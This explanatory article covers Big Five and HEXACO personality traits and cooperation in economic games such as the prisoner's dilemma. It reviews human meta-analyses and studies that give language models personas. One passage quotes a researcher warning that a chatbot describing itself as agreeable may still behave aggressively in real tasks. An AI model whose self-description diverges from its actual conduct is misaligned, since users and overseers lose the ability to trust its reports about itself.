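# Big Five personality traits and cooperation in people and in language model agents

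## The Big Five, cooperation games and personas for language models

The Big Five are the broad personality traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists usually measure them by questionnaire. For decades they have compared people's scores with their behavior in simple games, often played for money, where a player can profit at someone else's expense or give up a little so that everyone does better. Since 2023 researchers have been running much the same experiments on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give a model a personality, most often by describing one in its instructions, and then have it play the games.

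Developers increasingly use language models as agents that act for somebody in dealings with people or other agents. Anyone who wants such an agent to cooperate might try to make it agreeable, because agreeableness is associated with cooperation in people. That makes sense only if agreeableness affects a model roughly as it affects a person. It is not obvious that it should, since a model's agreeableness may come from one sentence in a prompt rather than develop over a lifetime, as a person's does.

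### The five traits and their scores

John, Naumann and Soto (2008), in *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, trace the five traits to dictionaries and the assumption that most socially important differences between people have their own words. In 1936 the psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert collected almost 18,000 English terms that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's. Later researchers shortened the list, had people rate themselves and others on the remaining words, and looked for words that tend to describe the same people, such as "kind" and "trusting". They repeatedly found five clusters. Lewis Goldberg named them the Big Five in 1981 because each is so broad, and the name does not imply that people differ in only five ways. The evidence for the five traits is strongest in English and other Germanic languages, and it is weaker for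 openness than for the other four.

The sample items below are from UBC Sauder's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)*. The full questionnaire has 44 short phrases and takes five to ten minutes to complete.

| Trait | What it covers | Sample item: "I see myself as someone who..." |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Originality, curiosity, ingenuity | is original, comes up with new ideas |
| Conscientiousness | Order, responsibility, dependability | perseveres until the task is finished |
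| Extraversion | Talkativeness, assertiveness, energy | is talkative |
| Agreeableness | Kindness, trust, willingness to put others' interests beside one's own | is helpful and unselfish with others |
| Neuroticism | Being easily upset; the opposite of emotional stability | is depressed, blue |

People answer each item from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly), and the score for a trait is the average over its eight to ten items. Some items are scored in reverse. The scoring key in *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research* lists nine items for agreeableness, and four of them describe a disagreeable person, such as one who "starts quarrels with others". The scorer subtracts the answers to those four from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4. This guards against some people's tendency to agree with any statement in a questionnaire, which Soto and John (2017) discuss at length in *The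 Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*. Someone who answered 5 to all nine agreeableness items would score 3.2, close to the middle of the scale.

One of the nine agreeableness items is "Likes to cooperate with others". So even in people, a link between agreeableness and cooperation is partly a link between how cooperative they say they are and how they then act. The overlap is mild because the questionnaire has eight other agreeableness items, but it becomes a much bigger problem when an experimenter writes the same kind of phrase into a model's instructions.

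### HEXACO, the six-trait alternative

Some of the human research uses a six-trait model of personality called HEXACO instead of the Big Five. Kibeom Lee and Michael Ashton began building its questionnaire in 2000, after studies of trait words in several languages had pointed to six clusters. *Connectedness to Nature and to Humanity* notes that extraversion, conscientiousness and openness are very similar in both models. The remaining traits are defined differently, and most of the difference is in the traits related to cooperation.

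HEXACO adds honesty-humility, the tendency to deal fairly with others even when one could safely exploit them. In *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, Lee and Ashton describe high scorers as people who avoid manipulating others for gain and feel little temptation to break rules. HEXACO agreeableness is narrower than Big Five agreeableness and covers patience, leniency and forgiveness. UBC Sauder's *HEXACO Personality Inventory (HEXACO PI)* quotes a typical item, "I rarely hold a grudge, even against people who have badly wronged me." Sympathy and soft-heartedness, which are part of agreeableness in the Big Five, are spread across several HEXACO traits, and Lee and Ashton gave altruism a separate scale.

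Deciding whether to take the whole pot when nobody can retaliate tests a player's honesty-humility, while deciding whether to cooperate again with a partner who has just cheated tests HEXACO agreeableness. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* calls these active and reactive cooperation, respectively. Big Five agreeableness covers a good deal of both, so a finding about "agreeableness" means little unless the reader knows which questionnaire was used.

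### The games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard payoffs, in which each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets 0.

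Defecting therefore gives a player more whatever the other player does. It yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Yet two players who both reason this way get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Military build-ups between nations and doping in elite sport have this structure. The usual measure of behaviour is the cooperation rate, the share of a player's decisions that are cooperative.

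Four other games come up often, and Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet (2020), in *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*, set out the rules of each.

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. Giving to charity is similar. Since the recipient cannot react in either case, a purely self-interested person has no reason to give anything.

In the ultimatum game, the second player can reject the offer, which leaves both players with nothing. A generous offer may therefore come from kindness or from fear of rejection.

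In the trust game, the first player sends some money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player returns as much as they like. The first player takes a risk, because the second may return nothing. The second player's decision is closer to giving in the dictator game, except that they now have a favour to repay.

In the public goods game, each member of a group can put money into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and splits equally among everyone. If the group has four members and the pot is doubled, each coin contributed returns half a coin to every member, including the contributor. Each member therefore earns the most by contributing nothing, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes.

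### Repetition and the fixed opponents

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the other player has no chance to retaliate against a defector. When the same pair plays many rounds and both remember what happened, defecting now can mean fewer points later. Defecting against a cooperator earns 5 points instead of 3, a one-time gain of two. If the other player responds by defecting from then on, the first defector gets two points fewer in every later round, because mutual defection gives each player 1 point and mutual cooperation gives each 3. With enough rounds ahead, even a purely selfish player has reason to cooperate.

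A known last round complicates this, because nobody can punish a defection in that round. If both players in a ten-round game see this, they expect defection in round ten whatever happens in round nine, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Real players often do not reason that far back, and Sakai and colleagues cite both theory and experiments in which repeated play sustains cooperation under suitable conditions.

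Many tests of language models use opponents that follow a fixed rule. The table lists the five opponents that Sakai and colleagues use and the points a player would score against each over ten rounds with three simple plans. The scores against the random opponent are averages.

| Opponent | Its rule | Always cooperate | Always defect | Cooperate nine times, then defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates in every round | 30 | 50 | 32 |
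| Always defect | Defects in every round | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Random | Chooses by chance each round | 15 | 30 | 16.5 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then copies the other player's last move | 30 | 14 | 32 |
| Grim trigger | Cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for good | 30 | 14 | 32 |

Tit-for-tat and grim trigger look the same in the table, but they respond differently to a single defection. A player who defects in round one and cooperates in every later round scores 29 points against tit-for-tat but only 5 against grim trigger.

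The same cooperation rate can therefore mean different things. Always cooperating is close to the best strategy against tit-for-tat, but against an opponent that always defects, it helps only that opponent. A slightly lower rate is also not always a sign of ill will. Sakai and colleagues found that GPT-5, when it played without any personality in its prompt, often cooperated until the final round and then defected, which is the plan in the last column.

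### Correlations, and the difference between measuring a trait and assigning one

Studies of people mostly report a correlation, written *r*, which is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measurements go together. When *r* is 1, knowing one measurement is enough to work out the other exactly. When *r* is 0, people who score high on one measurement are, on average, no higher or lower than everyone else on the other. When *r* is negative, one measurement tends to fall as the other rises.

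Thielmann and colleagues report that people's behaviour correlates at around 0.70 to 0.80 when they play the same game on two occasions, but at only about 0.40 between one game and another. It would be surprising if a questionnaire predicted behaviour much better than another game does. Across the 51 personality traits they examined, the average correlations with behaviour ranged from −0.18 to 0.26.

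Studies of models more often report a difference in cooperation rate than a correlation, but a correlation can be roughly converted into such a difference. Suppose half of a group scores high on a trait, and half of the group cooperates. A correlation of 0.20 then means that 60 per cent of the high scorers cooperate and 40 per cent of the low scorers do. A correlation of 1 would mean that all of the high scorers cooperate and none of the low scorers do.

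Researchers can only measure personality traits in people, but they can assign them to language models. A person's agreeableness comes with their age, upbringing, income and other traits, any of which might be the real reason for their behaviour. An experimenter can have the same model play a game once as highly agreeable and once as highly disagreeable, with everything else held fixed, so the assignment must have caused any reliable difference. The evidence on models is cleaner in that respect, but it shows the effect of an instruction or an intervention, and whether that amounts to a trait in the psychologist's sense remains open.

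Assigned traits also tend to be extreme. In the human figures that Sakai and colleagues use for comparison, agreeableness averages 3.66 with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.72. They set their models to 1 and then to 5, a difference of about five and a half standard deviations. If people are split into a more agreeable and a less agreeable half, the averages of the two halves differ by only about 1.6 standard deviations, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. Some of the gap in effect size between models and people therefore comes from the wider range of assigned scores.

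### Three ways a model comes to have a trait score

A researcher can give the model the questionnaire and collect a self-report. Sakai and colleagues did this 20 times with each of three OpenAI models and averaged the results. All three scored higher on agreeableness than the average person, at 4.24 to 4.27, and much lower on neuroticism. The scores hardly varied between runs, which Sakai and colleagues interpreted as a stable personality. Their comparison with the wider spread in human scores is less convincing, because the human spread reflects differences between many people, not one person answering the same questions repeatedly, as each model did.

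A researcher can also assign traits to a model rather than measure them with a self-report. One method is a persona prompt, a text given to the model before it acts that tells it which traits it has. The prompt may contain scores, adjectives, whole sentences or a mixture, and the wording matters a good deal. Another method, activation steering, strengthens or weakens a trait without such a description, by adding a direction to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

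Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, asked whether a questionnaire measures anything in a model. They tested 18 models from the PaLM, Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and GPT families. Calculating a correlation requires many sets of scores, but each model gives only one, so they simulated 1,250 respondents per model by varying the prompt. Each simulated respondent was a different combination of one of 50 short self-descriptions (such as "I like to remodel homes"), placed before the questionnaire item, one of five versions of the instructions and one of five versions of the answer options. They presented each item separately and recorded the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

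To check whether two tests of the same trait agree, the researchers compared a 300-item questionnaire with the 44-item BFI. The average correlation was 0.90 in both GPT-4o and Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model. Agreement depended mostly on training. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the correlation was zero before it was trained to follow instructions and about 0.8 afterwards. In the larger instruction-trained models, higher agreeableness also went with lower scores on an aggression questionnaire, as it does in people.

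Serapio-García and colleagues then tried to shape the traits by combining 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely" to set a trait at any of nine levels. In 11 of the 12 models they tried, questionnaire scores rose almost in step with the level in the prompt. Between the lowest and highest settings, Flan-PaLM 540B's scores moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4. Setting all five traits at once worked less well, though the best models' scores still moved by at least 2.5 points. The adjectives for agreeableness include "uncooperative" and "cooperative". This is harmless when shaping questionnaire answers, but using those words in the prompt for a cooperation game would partly test whether the model follows instructions.

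To look beyond questionnaires, Serapio-García and colleagues had the largest model in each of four families write social media posts under the same shaping prompts, and used separate software to rate the personality in the posts. Questionnaire scores and ratings correlated at 0.67 on average, against 0.38 in earlier research on people. The higher correlation may not mean that traits show more strongly in models' behavior than in people's, because the same prompt produced both the questionnaire answers and the posts. Sounding kind in a post also loses the writer no points, whereas cooperating in a game can. The researchers acknowledge that single posts, without back-and-forth, may give only a partial picture.

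The journal version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 with the same main findings. Serapio-García warned in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and still "behave aggressively when carrying out real-world tasks with the same prompts." Games with something at stake can show how often that happens.

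### Four senses of transfer

"The same traits matter in models" could mean several things, and a result can hold in one sense while failing in the others. Transfer here means a match between human and model trait effects in any of these four respects:

- Sign. If agreeable people cooperate more than disagreeable ones, a model with high agreeableness should cooperate more than the same model with low agreeableness.
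- Order of the traits. If agreeableness predicts cooperation better than extraversion does in people, it should also do so in models.
- Size. If a trait separates people who cooperate 60 per cent of the time from people who cooperate 40 per cent of the time, it should not move a model from 0 to 100.
- Dependence on the situation. If a trait shows in people mainly when they can exploit someone safely, its effect on a model should shrink once the other player can retaliate.

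## How strongly the Big Five predict cooperation in people

To tell whether a trait has the same effect in a model as in a person, we first need an estimate of its effect in people. The best source is the meta-analysis by Thielmann and colleagues, which pools 60 years of experiments. It covers 770 studies with 152,077 participants and includes 3,523 correlations, each between one of 51 personality traits and behaviour in a game.

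The six games are the five described earlier and the commons dilemma. In the commons dilemma, each member of a group decides how much to take from a shared stock that regrows between rounds, like fish in a fishery. Taking less is the cooperative choice. The prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the commons dilemma are called social dilemmas. The meta-analysis is about prosocial behaviour, which is broader than cooperation and includes giving money away in the dictator game and accepting a low offer in the ultimatum game.

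The participants were mostly young, with an average age of 26, and a third of the studies came from the United States. Nearly all the trait scores came from self-reports.

More than half of the correlations were unpublished. Thielmann and colleagues asked 385 researchers for missing results, and about half sent some. Including unpublished results matters because researchers often don't publish weak ones. According to the *Supplemental Materials accompanying the manuscript "Personality and Prosocial Behavior"*, the average correlation for agreeableness was 0.14 in published results and 0.10 in unpublished ones.

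Thielmann and colleagues corrected their averages for noise in the questionnaire scores, which weakens correlations. They divided each correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how consistently people answer items about the same trait. If the reliability is 0.70, an observed correlation of 0.10 becomes 0.12. They did not correct for noise in the game decisions, so the averages estimate how well a perfectly measured trait would predict the behaviour these studies recorded, usually a single decision.

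### The averages across all six games

The table lists the Big Five and, for comparison, the two HEXACO traits most relevant to cooperation. The fifth column gives the 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the average is estimated.

| Trait | Samples | People | Correlation | Range | Before correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 128 | 24,282 | 0.12 | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.10 |
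| Openness | 164 | 32,284 | 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Extraversion | 173 | 32,753 | 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Neuroticism | 115 | 22,713 | 0.00 | −0.02 to 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Conscientiousness | 158 | 31,919 | −0.01 | −0.02 to 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Honesty-humility (HEXACO) | 80 | 16,903 | 0.20 | 0.17 to 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness (HEXACO) | 68 | 13,674 | 0.10 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.09 |

Of the Big Five, only agreeableness and openness predict prosocial behaviour. Each of the other three traits was studied in more than 22,000 people, so any average effect they have must be tiny. Agreeableness has a correlation of 0.12 with prosocial behaviour. This means that if half of a group cooperates, about 56 per cent of the more agreeable half do so, compared with about 44 per cent of the less agreeable half. The correlation varies between studies, and Thielmann and colleagues estimate that its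 true value in a new study would usually lie between 0.02 and 0.21.

The figure for agreeableness is lower than one might expect, given that they define the trait as differences in "the motivation to cooperate (vs. acting selfishly) in resource conflicts" and the games are resource conflicts. People's reports of how agreeable they are only weakly predict what they will do in the games.

Honesty-humility is a considerably better predictor. Of all 51 traits, only guilt proneness (0.22) and social value orientation (0.26) have higher average correlations. Social value orientation is the weight a person gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to divide hypothetical sums of money, so its correlation is partly between one game and another.

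### Why some traits should matter and others should not

To explain this pattern, Thielmann and colleagues start from the idea that a trait can affect behaviour only if the situation provides an opportunity to express it, which they call a situational affordance. For example, a forgiving person and a vengeful one will act alike if nobody has wronged them. They identify four such affordances in the games.

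The first is exploitation, the chance to gain by making someone else worse off, especially when that person cannot retaliate. It lets people show how much they care about others regardless of how others treat them. Honesty-humility, greed and Machiavellianism (the tendency to manipulate people for personal gain) should matter here. Every role in the six games offers some chance to exploit, except the second player in the ultimatum game, who can only accept or reject an offer.

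Reciprocity is the chance to respond to what somebody has already done. The second player in the ultimatum game has this chance, and so does anyone who meets the same partner repeatedly. In these situations, people show how much their concern for others depends on how others have behaved. The relevant traits include forgiveness and HEXACO agreeableness.

In a repeated game, a player may also have to pass up a quick gain to keep a profitable partner, which Thielmann and colleagues call temporal conflict. Passing up the gain takes self-control, so conscientious players should cooperate more and impulsive players less.

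The last affordance, dependence under uncertainty, arises when a player's outcome depends on what another person will do and the player has to choose before finding out, as the first player in a trust game does. Players' beliefs about others should then guide their choices, which makes their general tendency to trust and their willingness to take risks relevant.

Big Five agreeableness is broad enough to be relevant to three of the four: exploitation, reciprocity and dependence under uncertainty. Openness, extraversion and neuroticism have no obvious connection to any of them, and Thielmann and colleagues predicted that they would not matter.

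Most of the results match the predictions. Of the 33 traits with a conceptual link to at least one affordance, 27 had a statistically significant correlation with prosocial behaviour, compared with three of the 18 traits without such a link. But the support is uneven. Nine of the ten traits with the strongest correlations are ones expected to affect behaviour when a person can exploit others. Traits related to self-control, including conscientiousness, had correlations close to zero, even though several of the games involve temporal conflict. Openness is one of the three traits that correlated with prosocial behaviour despite having no link to an affordance, though its correlation was small.

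This test is fairly easy to pass, because the 33 linked traits include altruism, greed and sadism, whose definitions already describe how somebody treats other people. We would expect them to predict generosity better than optimism or self-esteem do. Thielmann and colleagues also acknowledge that their public plan for the study did not yet contain the full framework, although they settled every prediction before they analysed the data. Comparing games is a harder test, because the same trait should have a large effect in some games and none in others.

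### Agreeableness and honesty-humility game by game

The separate figures for the three social dilemmas come from the supplemental materials. All the others are in the paper.

| Game and role | Agreeableness (Big Five) | Honesty-humility | Agreeableness (HEXACO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Trust game, second player | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Trust game, first player | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
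| Ultimatum game, first player | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Ultimatum game, second player | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Social dilemmas together | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Public goods game | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Commons dilemma | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The results for honesty-humility match the framework almost exactly. The trait predicts behavior most strongly when a player can take money from someone who cannot respond, less strongly when the other player can respond, and barely at all for the second player in the ultimatum game, who has nobody to exploit.

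Big Five agreeableness correlates positively with cooperation in every game, but the differences between games are harder to explain. Thielmann and colleagues expected a weaker correlation for the first player in the ultimatum game, because an agreeable person who expects others to be kind has less reason to fear a rejection and so less reason to make a generous offer. The correlation there is low, at 0.08, but the correlations for the second player and for social dilemmas are just as low, and a statistical test of the predicted pattern was not significant. The correlation for HEXACO agreeableness is highest for the second player in the ultimatum game, as expected, but the differences between games are too small to distinguish from chance.

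The type of game a study used explained 71.4% of the variation in correlations for honesty-humility, 31.9% for Big Five agreeableness, and none for HEXACO agreeableness. These percentages describe differences between correlations, so the 71.4% figure does not mean that honesty-humility and the game together account for most of what people do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, which many of the language model experiments use, the correlation between agreeableness and cooperation in people is only 0.05 (27 samples, 5,624 people, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.08). A correlation of that size is equivalent to 52.5 per cent of more agreeable people cooperating, compared with 47.5 per cent of less agreeable people. The correlation for openness is 0.04, with almost the same interval. Agreeableness clearly predicts cooperation better than openness across all games combined, but not in the prisoner's dilemma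 alone. Honesty-humility, at 0.20, has a correlation about four times as large as either.

The choice of questionnaire makes as much difference as the choice of game. In 11 samples that used the Big Five Aspects Scale, agreeableness correlated with prosocial behaviour at 0.21. With other questionnaires, the average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.13, and it was 0.09 with the Big Five Inventory. Agreeableness was the only one of the ten most-studied traits for which the questionnaire made a significant difference.

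### Repeated play, money, deception and temptation

Thielmann and colleagues also checked whether details of the experiments change how strongly traits predict behavior. The table gives the results for Big Five agreeableness, with the number of samples in brackets. The rows on repetition and temptation cover only social dilemmas, and the rows on temptation also leave out the commons dilemma.

| Feature of the experiment | Agreeableness without it | Agreeableness with it |
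|---|---|---|
| Repeated play with the same people | 0.08 (26) | 0.03 (16) |
| Real payment that depends on decisions | 0.14 (24) | 0.11 (87) |
| Deception of participants | 0.12 (86) | 0.10 (34) |
| Strong temptation to defect | 0.04 (17) | 0.05 (15) |

They expected agreeableness to predict cooperation better in repeated games, because repetition gives players something to forgive or avenge. If anything, it predicted cooperation less well. The difference between single and repeated games is not significant, but neither is the estimate of 0.03 for repeated games, so there is no good evidence that agreeable people cooperate more in repeated social dilemmas. As expected, the estimate for HEXACO agreeableness was higher in repeated games (0.18) than in single encounters (0.07). That fits a trait that covers patience and forgiveness, but the repeated-game figure comes from only four samples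 with 466 people. The estimates for conscientiousness and self-control were near zero in both kinds of game.

Playing for real money made little difference to how strongly traits predicted cooperation. Among the 28 traits with enough data, only Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy had significantly different correlations, and all three predicted selfishness more strongly when no money was at stake. Imaginary money could have inflated the correlations, because people who like to describe themselves as kind might also act kind when it costs them nothing. It could also have hidden the differences between people, because almost everyone might act generously. The small difference makes it easier to compare these results with those from language models, which play for points that they cannot spend.

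Studies that deceived participants often told them they were playing with another person when a computer program was making the other player's moves. Suspicious participants might play less naturally, but correlations were not systematically lower in studies that used deception. Thielmann and colleagues still warn against concluding that deception is harmless, since people who take part in many studies may learn to expect it. They excluded studies in which participants knew their partner was a machine, so their averages describe how people treat partners they believe are human.

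For the temptation to defect, they used a number called the K index, which comes from the four payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma:

K = (R − P) / (T − S)

R is the payoff when both players cooperate, and P is the payoff when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. With the standard payoffs (R = 3, P = 1, T = 5, S = 0), K is (3 − 1) / (5 − 0), or 0.4, which is also the average across the studies. A higher K means less temptation to defect. For example, raising R from 3 to 4 increases K to 0.6 and reduces the gain from defecting against a cooperator from two points to one.

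Traits that involve caring about others should predict cooperation best when the temptation to be selfish is strongest, and as a group they did. Honesty-humility correlated with cooperation at 0.19 in games with strong temptation and at 0.15 in the rest. The same test was statistically significant for agreeableness, but the evidence is weak because the test was one-sided, used 26 results, and found an effect only about two standard errors from zero. Simply splitting the studies gives correlations for agreeableness of 0.05 with strong temptation and 0.04 in the rest.

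Machiavellianism had the reverse pattern, with a correlation of −0.10 under strong temptation and −0.22 under weak temptation. People who score high on it differ most from others when there is little to gain from defecting. Thielmann and colleagues take this as a sign that such traits are more than a lack of kindness. Lowering someone's agreeableness may therefore not simply reverse the effect of raising it.

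### A smaller meta-analysis with individual data

A year earlier, Kline, Bankert and colleagues (2019) asked much the same question in a paper also called *Personality and Prosocial Behavior*. They used far fewer studies (15), but worked with nearly 2,500 individual observations instead of one average result per study. Their multilevel model estimated differences between people and between studies at the same time. They chose a Bayesian model partly because such models work well with a small number of studies.

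They found that agreeableness and openness were associated with more prosocial behaviour and that the other three traits were not. The result held when they changed the details of the model and the way they defined prosocial behaviour. Thielmann and colleagues reached the same conclusion about all five traits.

The two teams analysed their data quite differently, so their agreement suggests that the result doesn't depend on the method of analysis. It is weaker as a replication, because the two meta-analyses probably share much of their evidence. Thielmann and colleagues looked for studies in the references of earlier meta-analyses, including the one by Kline and colleagues. All 15 studies that Kline and colleagues used were also published, and published results for agreeableness tend to be somewhat higher than unpublished ones.

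Kline and colleagues found no evidence that people behave less prosocially when real money is at stake. Thielmann and colleagues report that payment made little difference to the correlation between a trait and behaviour. These are separate findings, because money could make everyone less generous by the same amount without changing that correlation.

### What the correlations leave open about cause

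In most of these studies, researchers controlled the game but could not assign personalities, so agreeable people may give more because of something else that tends to come with agreeableness.

The meta-analysis contains examples of this problem. People who generally trust others gave more in the dictator game (a correlation of 0.13), where trust should be irrelevant because the other player does nothing. Thielmann and colleagues suggest that people who care about others also tend to think well of them, so a trust questionnaire partly measures kindness. Forgiveness had its highest correlation, 0.16, in the same game, although the recipient has done nothing to forgive.

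Agreeableness could owe its correlation with behaviour to honesty-humility in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that the two traits correlate at 0.50 and that only honesty-humility affects behaviour, with its average correlation of 0.20. Agreeableness would then correlate with behaviour at 0.50 × 0.20, or 0.10, despite having no effect of its own. That is most of the 0.12 in the table. Thielmann and colleagues analysed each trait without holding the others constant, so their averages cannot rule this out.

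Causation could also run the other way, since someone who has usually benefited from cooperating may come to describe themselves as trusting and helpful. Comparing people does not show how one person's behavior would change if they became more agreeable, and a researcher who changes a language model's prompt is doing something closer to changing one person.

### Whether correlations this small matter

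Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that is associated with the trait. For agreeableness, that share is 1.4 per cent across all games and 0.25 per cent in the prisoner's dilemma. For honesty-humility, it is 4 per cent. If half of a group cooperates, someone who guessed that the more agreeable half were the cooperators would be right about each person 56 times in 100, on average, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

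Thielmann and colleagues argue that such figures should not be dismissed, since the usual effects in social and personality psychology reach only about 0.20. This comparison suggests that agreeableness is not an unusually bad predictor, but it does not show that the prediction is useful.

Their better argument is that small effects of personality add up over many decisions. Most of the studies recorded a single decision, which also depends on many other things, including mood and how well the player understood the rules. Over many decisions, those other influences should partly cancel out. The psychologists David Funder and Daniel Ozer, whom Thielmann and colleagues quote, made the same point about small effects of personality in 2019.

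A standard formula gives an idea of how much accumulation can help. If a trait correlates with one decision at r, and any two decisions correlate with each other at c, then the trait's correlation with the average of n decisions is

r × √(n / (1 + (n − 1) × c))

If agreeableness correlates at 0.12 with cooperation in one game (r), and cooperation in two different games correlates at the typical 0.40 (c), then agreeableness would correlate at about 0.18 with a person's average over ten games. Adding more games could never raise this above 0.19. Repeating the same game helps less, because c is then 0.70 and the limit is 0.14. Averaging makes agreeableness a somewhat better predictor, but still a weak one.

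Small differences can still add up to large totals across many people. If 1,000 people from the more agreeable half of a population and 1,000 from the less agreeable half each face one decision of this kind, about 560 of the first group will cooperate and about 440 of the second. A charity with a million potential donors, or a tax office that relies on honest returns, might care about a gap of that size even though it could not predict what any one person would do.

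How much this helps depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives about 525 against 475, or 505 against 495 at the bottom of the confidence interval.

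## How the situation changes what traits predict in people

Psychologists argued for decades about what correlations this small mean. In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, Walter Mischel pointed out that questionnaire scores rarely correlate with people's behaviour at more than about 0.30, and that people behave much less consistently across situations than the idea of a trait suggests. Part of his evidence came from the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. Children who cheated in one setting were only somewhat more likely than others to cheat in a different one. Mischel concluded that psychologists had overrated broad traits and should study how people respond to particular situations.

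People also behave inconsistently across games. *Behavioral Consistency within the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, by Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and colleagues, cites the team's earlier experiment in which the same people played seven games. The average correlation between choices in different games was only 0.22.

### Replies to Mischel

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is a poor measure of a person, just as a single question is a poor exam. He had people keep daily records of their feelings and behaviour. One day's records were a poor predictor of another's, but averages over a couple of weeks predicted each other well, often with correlations far above 0.30. This supports traits as descriptions of how somebody usually behaves, but it doesn't refute Mischel's point about single acts.

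William Fleeson made the idea more precise in 2001. He asked people several times a day how they were acting at that moment, such as how talkative or kind they were being. Over two weeks, the typical person went through most of the range on each trait, so even quiet people had very talkative hours. Yet each person's average hardly changed from one week to the next. On this view, a trait is a distribution of momentary states. An agreeable person acts kindly more often than other people do, but not in every choice.

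Mischel later distinguished strong situations, which make it obvious what to do, from weak ones, which leave it open. Almost everyone stops at a red light, for example, so personality has little to do with who stops. *Shyness Weakens the Agreeableness-Prosociality Association via Social Self-Efficacy* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes the same pattern in earlier research on helping. More and less agreeable people differed much less in helpfulness when experimenters asked them to imagine themselves in a victim's place.

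Trait activation theory, which Robert Tett and his colleagues developed around 2000, adds that a situation must also be relevant to the trait. For example, people can show how sociable they are at a party but not during an afternoon of working alone, however much freedom they have. The affordances in the previous section apply this idea to games.

Timothy Judge and Cindy Zapata tested both ideas on job performance in 2015. They collected published correlations between the Big Five and performance, and coded each occupation for how much freedom it gives workers and which traits are relevant to it. All five traits predicted performance better in jobs with unstructured work and room for discretion, as the idea of strong situations implies. A trait's relevance to the job also mattered. Extraversion predicted performance better in jobs that require social skills, and agreeableness was less of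 an advantage in competitive jobs. However, job performance builds up over months, so these results show how situations change a trait's effect on many acts combined, and a single choice in a game is harder to predict from traits.

### Why inconsistent results are hard to interpret

Experiments on the Big Five and cooperation have often contradicted each other. *Interactions between personality and institutions in cooperative behaviour in humans* (Schroeder, Nettle and McElreath, 2015) reviews about a dozen of them. In some, agreeable people cooperated more, but only in the first round, or only when a shared resource was close to running out. In others, agreeableness made no reliable difference. Extraversion and neuroticism each predicted more cooperation in some experiments and less in others. Schroeder and colleagues suspect that differences between the situations explain much of the conflict,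 but they acknowledge that the traits may have no real effect and that researchers may be publishing noise.

A small effect that stayed the same in every situation would also produce mixed results across studies. Suppose that agreeableness always correlates with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at 0.05, the pooled estimate. The samples behind that estimate average about 208 people. A study of that size would have only about a one-in-nine chance of producing a significant positive correlation, and a researcher would need roughly 3,100 people to raise that chance to 80 per cent.

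If a trait predicts behaviour in one experiment but not in another, that is weak evidence that the situation matters. Experiments give better evidence when they vary the situation, ideally for the same people, and test whether the correlation between trait and behaviour changes.

### Real and imaginary money

In *It pays to pay*, Loennqvist, Verkasalo and Walkowitz (2010) had 60 people play a prisoner's dilemma for real money and another 60 only imagine doing so. Players could cooperate to different degrees by choosing how much of a sum to transfer to another player, and the experimenters doubled each transfer. Transfers were about a quarter lower when the money was real, and personality predicted them only in the group that played for money.

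Low neuroticism and high openness mattered, but agreeableness did not. Neuroticism had its effect partly through attitudes to risk, because transferring money is a gamble on the other player and people high in neuroticism tend to dislike gambles. Schroeder and colleagues see the general result as a serious problem for studies without payment, because giving away imaginary money costs nothing.

But groups of 60 are too small for a conclusive comparison. Two correlations from groups of that size must differ by roughly 0.35 for the difference to be statistically significant, and no Big Five trait has an average effect close to that large. The pooled studies in the previous section also showed little difference between paid and unpaid games.

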